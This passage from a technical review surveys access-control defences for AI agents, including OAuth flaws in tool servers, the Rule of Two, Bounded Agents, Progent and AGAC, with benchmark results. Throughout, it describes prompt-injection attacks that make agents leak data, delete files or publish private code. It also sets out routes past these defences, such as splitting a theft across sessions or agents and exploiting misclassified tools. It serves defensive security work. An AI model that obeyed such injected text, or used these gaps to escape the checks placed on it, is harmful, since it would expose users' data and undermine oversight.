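| Lets an unknown client register any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Doesn't properly enforce PKCE | 81 | 68.1% |
| Doesn't show the user where the code will go | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |

The most common flaw lets an attacker register a client with their own return address and then send a user a sign-in link. If the user approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token and use the user's access. The researchers confirmed the flaws without taking over real users' accounts.

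The 119 servers are not a random sample, so the finding doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed. The team considered only the 1,118 that advertised automatic client registration, the feature behind the most common flaw. It then removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication, 573 it couldn't test and seven that behaved abnormally. Of those it couldn't test, 316 were behind strict corporate access controls and may well be better protected. The search engines also miss servers on private networks. Still, finding flaws in how 119 working services grant access is a poor result for a protocol meant to connect agents to people's accounts.

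### What the protocol requires

Two months after the study, the protocol's maintainers published a stricter revision. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server that exposes its tools to everyone can still comply. Servers on the user's own machine should take credentials from their local environment instead of using this procedure. For remote servers that do support authorisation, this document and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) set out rules that include these:

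| Party | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Name the intended server when requesting a token | Must |
| Client | Use PKCE, and stop if the authorisation server doesn't support it | Must |
| Client | Request only the scopes it needs | Should |
| Tool server | Reject tokens issued for any other server | Must |
| Tool server | Never pass the client's token on to another service | Must |
| Authorisation server | Accept only return addresses that exactly match registered ones | Must |
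| Authorisation server | Issue short-lived tokens | Should |

The ban on forwarding tokens matters because 81 of the 119 tested servers relied on another service. A file server that uses an outside search service has to obtain a separate token for it, so the search service never receives the token that gives access to the user's files.

Exact matching of return addresses doesn't stop the most common flaw in the study, because the registered address is the attacker's. The revision discourages automatic registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older authorisation servers. In its preferred replacement, the client identifies itself with a web address where the authorisation server can read a description of the client. The server must still decide whether to trust the client.

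The protocol's method for widening access can leave an agent with more than its current request needs. When a token is too narrow, the server should refuse the request and name the missing scopes. The client should then request a new token that combines those scopes with the ones it requested before:

| Request | Scope needed | Scopes in the agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Read | Read |
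| Save a correction | Write | Read and write |
| Read another file | Read | Read and write |

Combining scopes avoids repeated interruptions when an agent switches between reading and writing. But the procedure has no step for removing write access once the correction is saved, so the token in the last row is broader than the request.

A mail server can follow all of these rules and still deliver *S* to Bob. The assistant's token would name the right server, come from a properly protected sign-in and carry a scope for sending mail. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, notes that OAuth records the user's consent once, while the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never foresaw. Other software has to check whether each call still fits what the user wanted.

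The specification does allow a narrower check, because a server may work out the required scope from a request's arguments. A mail server could require one scope for writing to Alice and another for writing to Bob. With only the first scope in its token, the assistant couldn't send anything to Bob, but it could still send Alice the wrong file unless the server also checked the content.

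## Forbidding combinations of actions within a session

An effect contract lets an enforcement point check each call separately. The enforcement point can confirm that the grant covers both reading the ledger and writing to Alice, even if the harm comes from doing both. Pandey and colleagues measured this failure, and Spera proved it possible. The most direct remedy is a rule that forbids certain combinations of actions.

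### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally.

The third item covers far more than email, since an agent can also leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. One tool can supply all three items, as GitHub's tool server did in the leak of private repositories described earlier. Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from several sources, and then no vendor can fix it. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely. He considers filters that claim to catch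 95% of attacks inadequate by the standards of web security.

In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

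Property A of the Rule of Two is the same as in the trifecta. Property B adds sensitive systems, such as production servers, and property C adds changes of state, such as deleting a file or making a payment. The Rule of Two therefore covers attacks that do damage as well as the data theft described by the trifecta.

| What goes wrong | Does the trifecta rule out this agent? | Does the Rule of Two? |
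|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes an agent forward its user's inbox | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger's email makes an agent with no outside channel delete a production database | No | Yes |
| A web page makes an agent with no private data or sensitive access post spam | No | No |
| The report assistant, having read nothing untrusted, attaches the ledger to Alice's message by mistake | No | No |

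Meta's original diagram marked any combination of two properties as "safe". In an otherwise approving review, *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that untrusted input plus the ability to change state can do harm without any private data, as in the third row. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can only affect something like an isolated sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection only for teams that work out beforehand which systems an agent could do harm in and count all of them as sensitive.

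The last row shows a bigger gap for readers concerned about agents' mistakes. Both rules address prompt injection, and Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the threats its rule doesn't address. The invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription could have complied with the Rule of Two throughout if it had read only trusted records.

Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available. He cites a paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had found attack success rates near zero.

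### What human approval changes

Some tasks need all three properties within a single session. For these, Meta would forbid the agent to work autonomously and require supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. With approval, the agent still has all three properties but can't complete the dangerous step alone.

One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web (A) and holds the private information needed for bookings (B). The user has to confirm every reservation and payment. These confirmations would not stop the assistant from leaking data through a web request, so Meta also restricts it to visiting addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composed itself.

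Meta's other examples avoid the need for human involvement by removing a property. A web research agent has A and C, and runs in a sandboxed browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent with access to production systems has B and C, and software filters everything it reads according to who wrote it.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that approval is the weakest way to satisfy the rule when prompts are frequent. Meta also concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

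### Why withdrawing access is not enough

Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session. For example, an agent might research something on the internet and then switch permanently to working with internal systems without any means of communicating. The switch has to be permanent because an agent that went back online would still have what it had read in the internal systems in its context. The switch also has to limit what the agent can change internally, because any malicious instruction it picked up online is still in its context.

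An enforcement point that looks only at an agent's current access would miss this. Suppose the report assistant loses each kind of access before it gains the next:

| Time | Event | Properties of its current access | Properties since the session began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The assistant opens the ledger | Private data | Private data |
| 10:10 | Its access to the ledger ends | None | Private data |
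| 10:15 | It reads an email from a stranger | Untrusted input | Private data, untrusted input |
| 10:20 | Its mailbox access ends, and it asks to write to an outsider | External channel | All three |

The third column never contains more than one property, so a check on current access would allow the message at 10:20. But by then the context holds both the ledger's contents and whatever the stranger wrote, so a check on the fourth column would refuse the message.

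### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a scheme with this kind of memory, called elastic least privilege. Nobody has yet tested it on working agents. An agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can lease more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each lease adds the properties of the new access to the session, where they stay after the lease ends, until the agent's context is discarded. Agents that help with the task inherit these properties. Only the component that issues credentials can open a session, and only when an owner starts a task, so an agent can't clear these properties by asking for a new session.

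Extra authority costs more as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the forbidden properties that the session already has, counting those of the new request, the scheme multiplies the cost by

1 / (1 − φ)

| Properties in the session | φ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | None, because the issuer refuses the request |

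The issuer looks for a complete combination before it calculates any price, so no budget can buy the third property.

The multiplier applies to a basic charge per minute. In the paper's example, the charge is one unit for reading, three for writing and nine for administering. Repeated requests add a surcharge. Charges come out of the agent's budget, which refills slowly. A lease to read lasts up to 60 minutes and a lease to write up to 20, and the agent can return either early. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra authority.

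Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Anyone can post an issue there, so the session already has the untrusted-input property, and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add an external channel and raise the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that read for six minutes, then added write access for another six, would use 93 units, including the surcharge. Holding both kinds of access for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

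The paper's second illustration is an attack in which an injected instruction tells an agent summarising public issues to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent leases one private repository a minute. After eight, it doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth, and the owner receives a single request that grows to cover 22 repositories, which looks very odd for an agent summarising issues. The agent tries twice to publish the code through a pull request. The issuer refuses the first attempt while the agent still holds the private repositories. It refuses the second, about 15 minutes after that access has ended, because the session still has the private-data property.

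These figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the behaviour visible. The ban on the full combination prevented the theft, and the prices only limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long. The researchers acknowledge that the multiplier adds no guarantee of its own. It is meant to give agents a reason to prefer less authority, but whether they would respond is an open question. A budget also does little to prevent a disclosure that takes seconds.

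The persistent properties are the more convincing half of the proposal, but they can block legitimate work. A session gains the private-data property when it gets access to a private file, even if the agent never opens it. The ban would also cover copying private code to a public repository on the owner's instructions. A new session wouldn't help if it needed the same three properties, so the owner would have to approve an exception or have a trusted process clean the material first. An attacker could also block the agent's real work by making it waste its budget on useless requests.

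### How Bounded Agents works

Three properties describe the full range of office work only coarsely. *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026 by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, lets each organisation write its own list of forbidden combinations of actions. A gateway outside the model records each session's history and checks the list before every action.

An agent's scope has four parts: the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the pairs of action types *X* that may not occur in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway merges the scope being passed on with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

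*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

For the report assistant and the reviewing agent, the merger might look like this:

| Part | Assistant's scope | Reviewer's role | Merged scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Ledger, sales table, draft | Sales table, draft, style guide | Sales table, draft |
| Action types | Read, write, delete, send externally | Read, write, delete | Read, write, delete |
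| Data classes | Public, internal, confidential | Public, internal | Public, internal |
| Forbidden pairs | Read and send externally | Read and delete | Both pairs |

Permissions can only be removed and prohibitions only added. The reviewer can't send anything externally, so the first forbidden pair no longer affects it. The second pair prevents it from deleting any file after it has read one.

The gateway allows an action only if it passes six checks:

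1. The request comes from an identified member of the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within the merged scope, doesn't complete a forbidden combination, and stays within the session's budgets for things like irreversible effects and cost.
3. The request belongs to this task, this version of the policy and these parameters, so that nobody can reuse an old authorisation.
4. If the action could have a large impact, somebody has approved it. The gateway scores impact by how irreversible the action is, how far its effects reach and how sensitive the data are. Each approval works once, for exactly one action and set of parameters.
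5. The gateway can record the action in a log. If the log is unavailable, the gateway refuses.
6. The action fits the intent that the user declared at the start of the session.

Most of these checks concern a single action, but the result of the second depends on what the session has already done.

### What the theorems guarantee

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that the outcome needs at least two types of action and three assumptions hold:

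- The list is complete, which means that for every prohibited outcome it contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires.
- The gateway decides on one action at a time.
- The list stays fixed during the session.

To prove this, suppose an agent produced a prohibited outcome. It must have taken both actions of some pair on the list. When it requested the second, the first was already in the history, so the gateway would have refused the request.

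The second assumption rules out the kind of race that let two agents buy two laptops under a limit of one. Without it, one agent could ask to read the ledger just as another asked to write to an outsider, and each check might find an empty history.

The theorem does little more than restate what the gateway does, and the only difficulty is completing the list of forbidden pairs. The theorem also covers only pairs. An agent could read a confidential document, write its contents to a new file and send that file to a colleague without using any forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore adds forbidden sequences of three or more actions, with a similar proof. Order matters only for these longer sequences, so a ban on the pair of reading and sending also stops an agent from reading anything after it has sent a harmless greeting.

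A second theorem covers delegation from one agent to another. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1 for how much damage its misuse could do, and an agent can use only resources whose scores fit within its remaining budget, which is its ceiling minus what has been spent. Each agent inherits the previous agent's spending and can't have a higher ceiling, so the set of resources it can use never grows along the chain. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each step. If the first agent had a ceiling of 1 and nothing had been spent, it could use a customer record with a score of 0.72, but the second agent couldn't because its ceiling would be 0.70. The fourth agent's ceiling would be about 0.34, too low for a shared team document with a score of 0.40. The theorem doesn't guarantee that access shrinks, so an organisation that gave every agent the same ceiling would get no reduction.

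### Test results

Muruaga first tested the system on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injected attacks, without running a live model. For each case, the gateway received the session's history and the attacker's next tool call, and either allowed or refused the call. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Forbidden pairs in force | 544 data-stealing attacks | 510 direct-harm attacks |
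|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 |
| Complete list | 0 | 60.4 |
| Complete list with one pair removed | 39.9 | 82.0 |

With the complete list of forbidden combinations, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Removing one pair from the list let about 217 of them through. Most direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the complete list, because they needed only one action of a type the agent could already take. For instance, a payment to the wrong person doesn't complete any forbidden combination.

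The second test used AgentDojo and assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. In each of 609 combinations of task and attack, the test software itself inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, so the results don't depend on how well a particular model resists injection.

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 75% to 100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
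| Destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing something, such as a calendar or a payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros show that the gateway enforces a good list, but they leave open whether an organisation could write one. Muruaga prepared the classifications and forbidden combinations separately for each environment. The office environment, for example, needed eight action types for its 32 tools, along with seven forbidden pairs and eight longer forbidden sequences. The simulated attacker also didn't try to learn from refusals or spread an attack over many steps.

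Agents completed fewer tasks under protection. In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 949 combinations of task and attack, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

| Environment | Completed without the gateway | With approvals refused | With simulated approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
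| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The results in the last column are optimistic because people take time to answer and sometimes answer wrongly. On an idle laptop processor, 99% of the checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds.

### The attacks that got through

Eighteen of the 609 attacks succeeded despite the gateway. Fourteen of them made a type of change that the user had authorised for the task: 12 created a calendar event and two altered a scheduled payment. The other four deleted a file after reading one, which the gateway allowed because the list for the office environment did not pair reading with deleting.

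Muruaga does not consider either kind of failure a core limitation. A security team could define narrower action types and add the missing pair. But to separate a malicious calendar event from a legitimate one, the types would have to depend on who is invited and what the event contains, turning a short list of types into a long list of arguments. Forbidding an agent to read and delete in one session would also stop it from deleting duplicate files, since it has to read files to find the duplicates.

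Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, showed the effect of putting tools in the wrong category. The gateway blocked all 200 attacks meant to disrupt a system but only 140 of the 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used data exfiltration and data export tools, which the classifier had filed under "write". The list already had a pair that would have blocked both types if the classifier had filed them under "send externally". An error like this has the same result as a missing pair and is probably harder to find, because the list looks complete.

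### Progent and rules about arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about the arguments of each call, an approach that Muruaga leaves out. A rule might allow Slack messages only to one named person. Software blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, for example when the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email.

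| Event | Proposed change to the rules | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Allow a search for that one email | Initial policy |
| The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Add reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
| The agent learns the user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Automatic |
| A malicious email asks the agent to forward the inbox | Add sending email | Needs approval |

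A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, looks for any call that the new rules would allow and the old rules would refuse. If there is none, the change only narrows the agent's authority and takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the change needs approval. The malicious email may mislead the model that proposes changes, but that model can't widen the agent's authority on its own. This is attenuation applied to one agent over time, rather than along a chain of agents as in the merging rule.

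In tests with GPT-4o, an older model, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every expansion was approved automatically. The initial rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have far fewer decisions to make than someone who approves every command.

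Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the allowed calls, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to favour one product. It also has no separate list of forbidden combinations. To prevent an agent from sending anything after it has read something confidential, someone would have to write a rule for that case or rely on the model to propose one.

Muruaga compared the two systems on AgentDojo, using the same model for both and handwritten rules for Progent. No attack succeeded against either system in the environments available.

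| System | Banking tasks completed | Office tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 59.7% | 88.5% |
| *Bounded Agents*, with simulated approvals | 58.8% | 86.7% |

Progent led by a weighted average of 1.6 points, within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set in advance for counting the systems as equivalent. The comparison used a version of Progent from before the solver was added, and Muruaga's published files don't include the Progent results. The comparison gives little reason to prefer one system on AgentDojo, where either the pair of actions or the recipient is enough to reveal most thefts. The systems would differ more elsewhere. A rule about arguments could stop the assistant from sending *S* to Bob without blocking Alice, while a ban on pairs would have to block both. If an agent tried to send confidential text to a permitted recipient, a rule about recipients would allow it,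 but a ban on pairs could stop it.

### When the forbidden pair is the job

Data theft involves reading something confidential and then writing to an outsider, but so does sending the report to Alice, and so does much of the everyday work of lawyers, accountants and support staff.

Some designs give up such tasks. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) filters an agent's permissions before it starts work. In its fictional company, no agent that can read the database may send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the filter removes the outside channel. The report assistant could then write *S* but never send it. In one of the paper's own examples, an agent has to look up a software vulnerability online and check whether it affects the company's training pipeline. The agent may also have access to the company's AI models, so cutting off the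 internet protects them but also prevents the lookup.

*Bounded Agents* allows exceptions instead. If the intent declared at the start of a session explicitly authorises both actions in a pair, the gateway drops that pair for the session. The pairs it enforces are then

*X*<sub>eff</sub> = *X* \ *O*

where *O* is the set of excepted pairs. The agent can't add to *O* once the session has started, so an injected instruction can't create an exception. But the exception applies to types of action, not to particular files:

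| Treatment of "read and send externally" | *S* to Alice | The ledger to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Refuse | Refuse |
| Excepted for this session | Allow | Allow |
| What the user wants | Allow | Refuse |

Neither setting of the pair matches the last row. The theorem still holds after the exception, but only for outcomes that the shorter list covers, which no longer include sending the ledger to Alice. The fourth check might catch the mistake if external email scores high enough to need approval, since the user would then have to approve the exact message. Catching the wrong file would still depend on the user opening the attachment.

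Muruaga's system allows no exceptions for longer sequences. One sequence it blocks as an attack is reading, writing and then sending an internal message. The report assistant reads the records, writes a draft and passes it to the reviewing agent. If the gateway counted that last step as an internal message, it would refuse it, and the user could not authorise it for the session.

### Later sessions and other agents

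Muruaga designed 24 attack variants to get around the system, and the gateway blocked 23. The other variant read the data in one session and sent it in another. The gateway keeps a separate history for each session, so the second session's history didn't include the read.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the assistant reads the ledger on Monday and saves a note about the £2.3 million loss. On Thursday it opens the note in a new session and mentions the loss in a message to Alice. If the gateway classes the note as an ordinary internal file and forbids only the combination of confidential data and external messages, it will allow the message. Parkinson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent's memory and caches disappear when the session ends, which isn't true of an agent with long-term memory.

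Several agents can also divide a forbidden combination between them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a payments agent that has access to private records but not to any mailbox. Judged alone, this agent complies with the Rule of Two, but a stranger's text can still reach it if a second agent, which does handle incoming email, sends it messages. The paper therefore traces where text can travel within a team and requires that no agent able to change anything can be reached by both untrusted text and private data. In the corrected version of its example team, software extracts predefined fields from each incoming email, and the models never see the rest of the email. That works well for an invoice number or an amount, but a free-text field could still contain an instruction.

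Agents that share files need a record that stays with the files, like Flowsh's labels. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes one for coding agents, so that one agent can't write a secret to disk for another to send out. With such a record, Thursday's session would gain the private-data property as soon as the assistant opened the note.

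## Testing every action against one grant

A system can refuse every effect outside the task's grant instead of listing forbidden combinations. In November 2026, Wei and Xiong published the fullest attempt so far to do this for agents, a formal model called AGAC (Agentic Access Control). It tests each action against a single grant that covers data, identity and autonomy.

### The five parts of the model

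AGAC uses the grant defined earlier, with its permitted effects *C*, obligations *O*, constraints on sources *X* and conditions of validity Δ. The issuer gives the grant a version number and signs it before the agent starts work.

The model has five parts. Wei and Xiong don't use the three boundaries, but the parts correspond to them roughly like this:

| Part | What it settles | In the report workflow | Main boundary |
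|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Which effects the task may have | Alice may receive *S* | All three |
| Plan | Whether the agent's chosen method fits the grant | The local analysis fits and the hosted one doesn't | Autonomy |
| Delegation | What other agents may do | The reviewing agent may read the draft but not send it | Identity |
| Flow | Where data may go | *S* contains material from restricted records, so it needs a release | Data |
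| State | Whether the authority is still available | The grant is in force and *S* hasn't already gone out | Autonomy |

A requirement for human consent appears in the grant as an obligation. If the user must confirm the message, a signed record of that confirmation fulfills the obligation. Wei and Xiong also rank effects by how easily they can be undone. A standing grant may cover reading data and making reversible changes. Disclosures and unrecoverable payments need fresh human approval and separation of duty, meaning that no single person controls the whole process.

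### The Permit test

As before, the effect contract κ(*c*) lists everything that a call *c* may read, disclose, change or spend. For a plan π, let Ê(π) be the effects of all its calls taken together. Let λ be the labels on the data, and let σ be the record of what has happened so far, including reservations and completed actions. Under a grant γ, the test is

Permit(π, γ, σ) ⇔ [Ê(π) ⊆ *C*] ∧ [κ(*c*) ⊆ *C* for every call *c* in π] ∧ [*O* is complete] ∧ [λ allows the flows] ∧ [σ allows the reservation]

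| Clause | What must be true | When the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ê(π) ⊆ *C* | The grant covers every effect of the plan | Before work starts and after any change of plan |
| κ(*c*) ⊆ *C* | The grant covers every effect of this call | Just before each call |
| *O* is complete | Reviews and approvals have happened | Before anything leaves |
| λ allows the flows | The recipients may have the data | Before anything leaves |
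| σ allows the reservation | The grant is still in force and enough of any shared limit remains | In one indivisible step with the check on the call |

The clause on each call provides the protection, because it uses the contract for the tool's current version and applies to whatever call the agent actually makes. The clause on the plan adds no protection if the contracts stay the same, because a union of sets is inside *C* exactly when each set is. It is still useful because it lets the system reject the hosted analysis, and offer the local analysis instead, before the assistant has retrieved the broader dataset.

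The formula needs no separate clause for delegation, because when the reviewing agent acts, γ is the narrower grant that agent received. The formula leaves out the constraints on sources and the conditions of validity. A later definition in the paper includes both in what a grant permits, so an implementation would have to check them too.

The calculation itself takes little compute. Its running time grows with the number of calls multiplied by the number of clauses in the grant, so checking a plan with 20 calls against a grant with ten clauses needs about 200 comparisons, however much text the agent has read.

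### Running the report through the test

Suppose the grant allows one message and requires a review first.

| What the assistant tries | Effects in the contract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send *S* to Alice after the review | *S* goes to Alice | Allow |
| Send *S* to Alice before the review | *S* goes to Alice | Refuse, because an obligation is incomplete |
| Send *S* to Bob | *S* goes to Bob | Refuse, because the effect isn't in *C* |
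| Attach the ledger to Alice's message by mistake | The ledger goes to Alice | Refuse, because the effect isn't in *C* |
| Send *S* to Alice again | *S* goes to Alice | Refuse, because the one reservation is spent |
| Send *S* to Alice with a new version of the mail tool | *S* goes to Alice and to a scanning company | Refuse, until someone adds the company to the grant |

These results are the same whether an attacker misled the assistant or the assistant made a mistake. Only the review, not the test, could catch a wrong figure in *S*, because sending *S* to Alice is a permitted effect even if *S* contains errors.

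If the user writes a looser grant that names both Alice and Bob, a retrieved document containing an instruction to copy Bob could lead the assistant to choose him, and the action would pass the check on effects. Wei and Xiong regard this as a choice the user left open. Their constraints on sources are meant to ensure that the choice comes from the directory rather than the document. Enforcing this means tracing the address on the message back to its source, which is hard once the assistant has combined several sources in its own notes.

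### The five theorems

Wei and Xiong prove five results, each of which depends on assumptions about the surrounding system.

| Subject | What the theorem guarantees | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | No chain of agents can get permission for an effect outside the original grant | An enforcement point verifies every credential in the chain |
| Data | Nothing the agent reads can widen what the test permits | Grants and contracts arrive signed, separately from the data |
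| Soundness | Every effect that occurs is within the grant | Contracts are complete and every effect passes an enforcement point |
| Budgets | Agents that share a limit can't exceed it, even with retries | Reservations are indivisible, and the record of them is available and accurate |
| Composition | A chain of enforcement points loses no restriction | Labels and restrictions keep their meaning between systems |

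The theorem about data is the most relevant to prompt injection, and its proof is short:

1. An enforcement point permits a call *c* only if κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*.
2. Every effect of that call is in κ(*c*), so every permitted effect is in *C*.
3. Text that the agent reads can change which call it proposes and with what arguments, but the enforcement point tests whichever call arrives.
4. The text can't change *C* or κ, because the enforcement point accepts only signed grants and contracts. A grant forged in an email would fail the signature check.

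So text the agent reads can influence which permitted effects happen but can't cause any others. If the grant also fixes every detail, such as the file and the recipient, the text can't change those either. It could still make the agent give up or do permitted things in an unhelpful order.

Step 2 is true only if the contract is complete, and the mail tool's contract might omit the scanning company. The paper presents such an omission mainly as a failure of the soundness theorem, but the theorem about data also fails. An injected instruction could lead the assistant to use that tool, causing a disclosure the user never permitted.

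A bypass does wider damage because actions that use it are never tested. For example, the assistant might upload *S* through an unrestricted internet connection. Wei and Xiong list every theorem except the one on budgets as depending on complete enforcement. In practice, budgets depend on it too, because a purchase made outside the system reserves nothing from the budget.

### Simpler rules for combining decisions

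A team could instead keep its existing checks and combine their answers. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Kaul, Lan and Gupta propose a framework called AgentBound, unrelated to another system of that name that confines tool servers. Three authorities judge each action:

- the agent's delegated authorisation, which covers resources and spending limits;
- a "constitution" of rules signed by the agent's owner, such as when a refund needs a manager;
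- a contract from the site or service, describing how risky and reversible the action is.

Each of the three authorities returns permit, review or deny, and the most restrictive result applies. For example, if an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign that its delegation permits but its owner's rules mark for review, a person has to approve the launch. The action must meet the obligations set by all three authorities, and approval can't authorize an action that the delegation forbids. This prevents the mistake described earlier, in which a user's click releases a ledger that the user had no right to release.

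AgentBound also handles jobs that run while nobody is signed in, like the quarterly report, well. The owner signs a long-lived delegation that can't authorise any action directly. At the start of each run, software uses it to create a short-lived delegation tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the owner tightened the rules in May, the July run would follow the tighter rules without the owner signing in again.

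Like any collection of separate checks, the rule of taking the strictest answer can miss a problem that no single check covers. If all three authorities permit sending mail and none has a rule about recipients, the rule still lets *S* go to Bob. Wrong refusals also add up. If each authority independently refused 5% of legitimate actions, together they would refuse about 14%. Kaul and colleagues designed a benchmark that would measure such errors but have not reported results.

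Another approach is to intersect sets of permitted actions. Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, defines what an agent may do now as

requested authority ∩ current authority ∩ authority originally leased

The sets contain whole sequences of actions, so the rule can enforce limits on totals. Two $73 refunds would each pass a limit of $100 per refund, but together they would exceed a $100 limit on the total.

Matoi distinguishes knowing what an action will do from having permission to do it. Suppose the current limit is $80 per refund, and a support agent prepares a $73 refund and a notice to an internal helpdesk.

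| What changes before the refund | Is the earlier analysis of its effects still usable? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The dashboard's theme | Yes | Go ahead, if permission and budget still allow it |
| The limit falls to $40 | Yes | Refuse the refund |
| The notice would now go outside the company | No | Refuse the notice, and possibly the whole task |
| The reply confirming the refund gets lost | Yes | Find out whether the refund happened before trying again |

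Reusing the analysis instead of repeating the full check saved only 3.49% overall in a JavaScript version and 1.79% in a Python version. For workflows this simple, a team may as well repeat the whole check. In a scripted version of AgentDojo's banking tasks, Matoi's rules could express only five of the 16 user plans and seven of the nine attack plans. Matoi completed all five legitimate transfers and refused the seven attack plans under each of the five policies.

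Wang proves that no completed action exceeds any of the three sets if every action passes the check, the action checked is the one carried out, and permission changes and actions happen in a single agreed order. A company can meet these conditions within its own database. In a trial with GitHub, though, the software's last chance to check permission was just before it sent a request, and it couldn't recall the request if someone withdrew permission a moment later.

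A version number can at least let the system catch a stale approval before the request leaves. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order that the system authorises under version 41 of an agent's authority and then queues. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. The gateway should now reject the queued order, even though nobody has edited a policy. A prototype rejected such an order before it reached a simulated broker. A similar check would have caught the message to Alice that waited in a queue while she moved to a competitor, if the directory change had produced a new version.

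These simpler rules are easier to adopt than AGAC, and a team can use them with the permissions it already has. But an intersection is only as reliable as the descriptions of the actions in it. If one set contains "send mail" and another contains "send *S* to Alice", software can't compare them until something translates both into effects. AGAC's contracts are meant to provide that translation, which is why most of the objections to AGAC concern them.

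### Objections to AGAC

Outside services might never certify their effects. They have no obvious reason to, since a contract gives them extra work and a public record of any mistake. Under Wei and Xiong's rules, only a service's operator, or an auditor the operator has authorised, may sign its contract. If a mail provider declined, a customer couldn't write the contract itself, and would probably have to run its own mail gateway and sign a contract for that.

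The model also depends on attackers not controlling any of a few trusted parts: the service that issues grants, the credential store, the reservation record, the contract signers and the enforcement code. If someone obtains a grant by impersonating a finance director, every later check will enforce that grant as if it were valid. Wei and Xiong propose public logs of all contracts, so that a signer can't secretly give different versions to different customers. The logs would help people detect a stolen signing key but wouldn't prevent its use.

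The grant service would also have to keep a total for each user across tasks. Otherwise, an agent with a $50 limit per task could spend $500 over ten tasks without breaking the limit on any of them. In the paper's example, a user has a total budget of $50 and someone splits a purchase into tasks of $5 each, so the service refuses the eleventh task. If the service fails, all of the user's agents may have to stop.

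Tight grants would also obstruct useful work. The strongest guarantee against injected text requires the user to fix every detail in advance, but people use agents partly because they don't know the details. The rule on irreversible effects could be especially awkward, because fetching a web page discloses the requested address to the site's operator, and that disclosure can't be undone. A strict reading would require fresh human approval for any task that involves a web search, and approvals that frequent might provide little protection.

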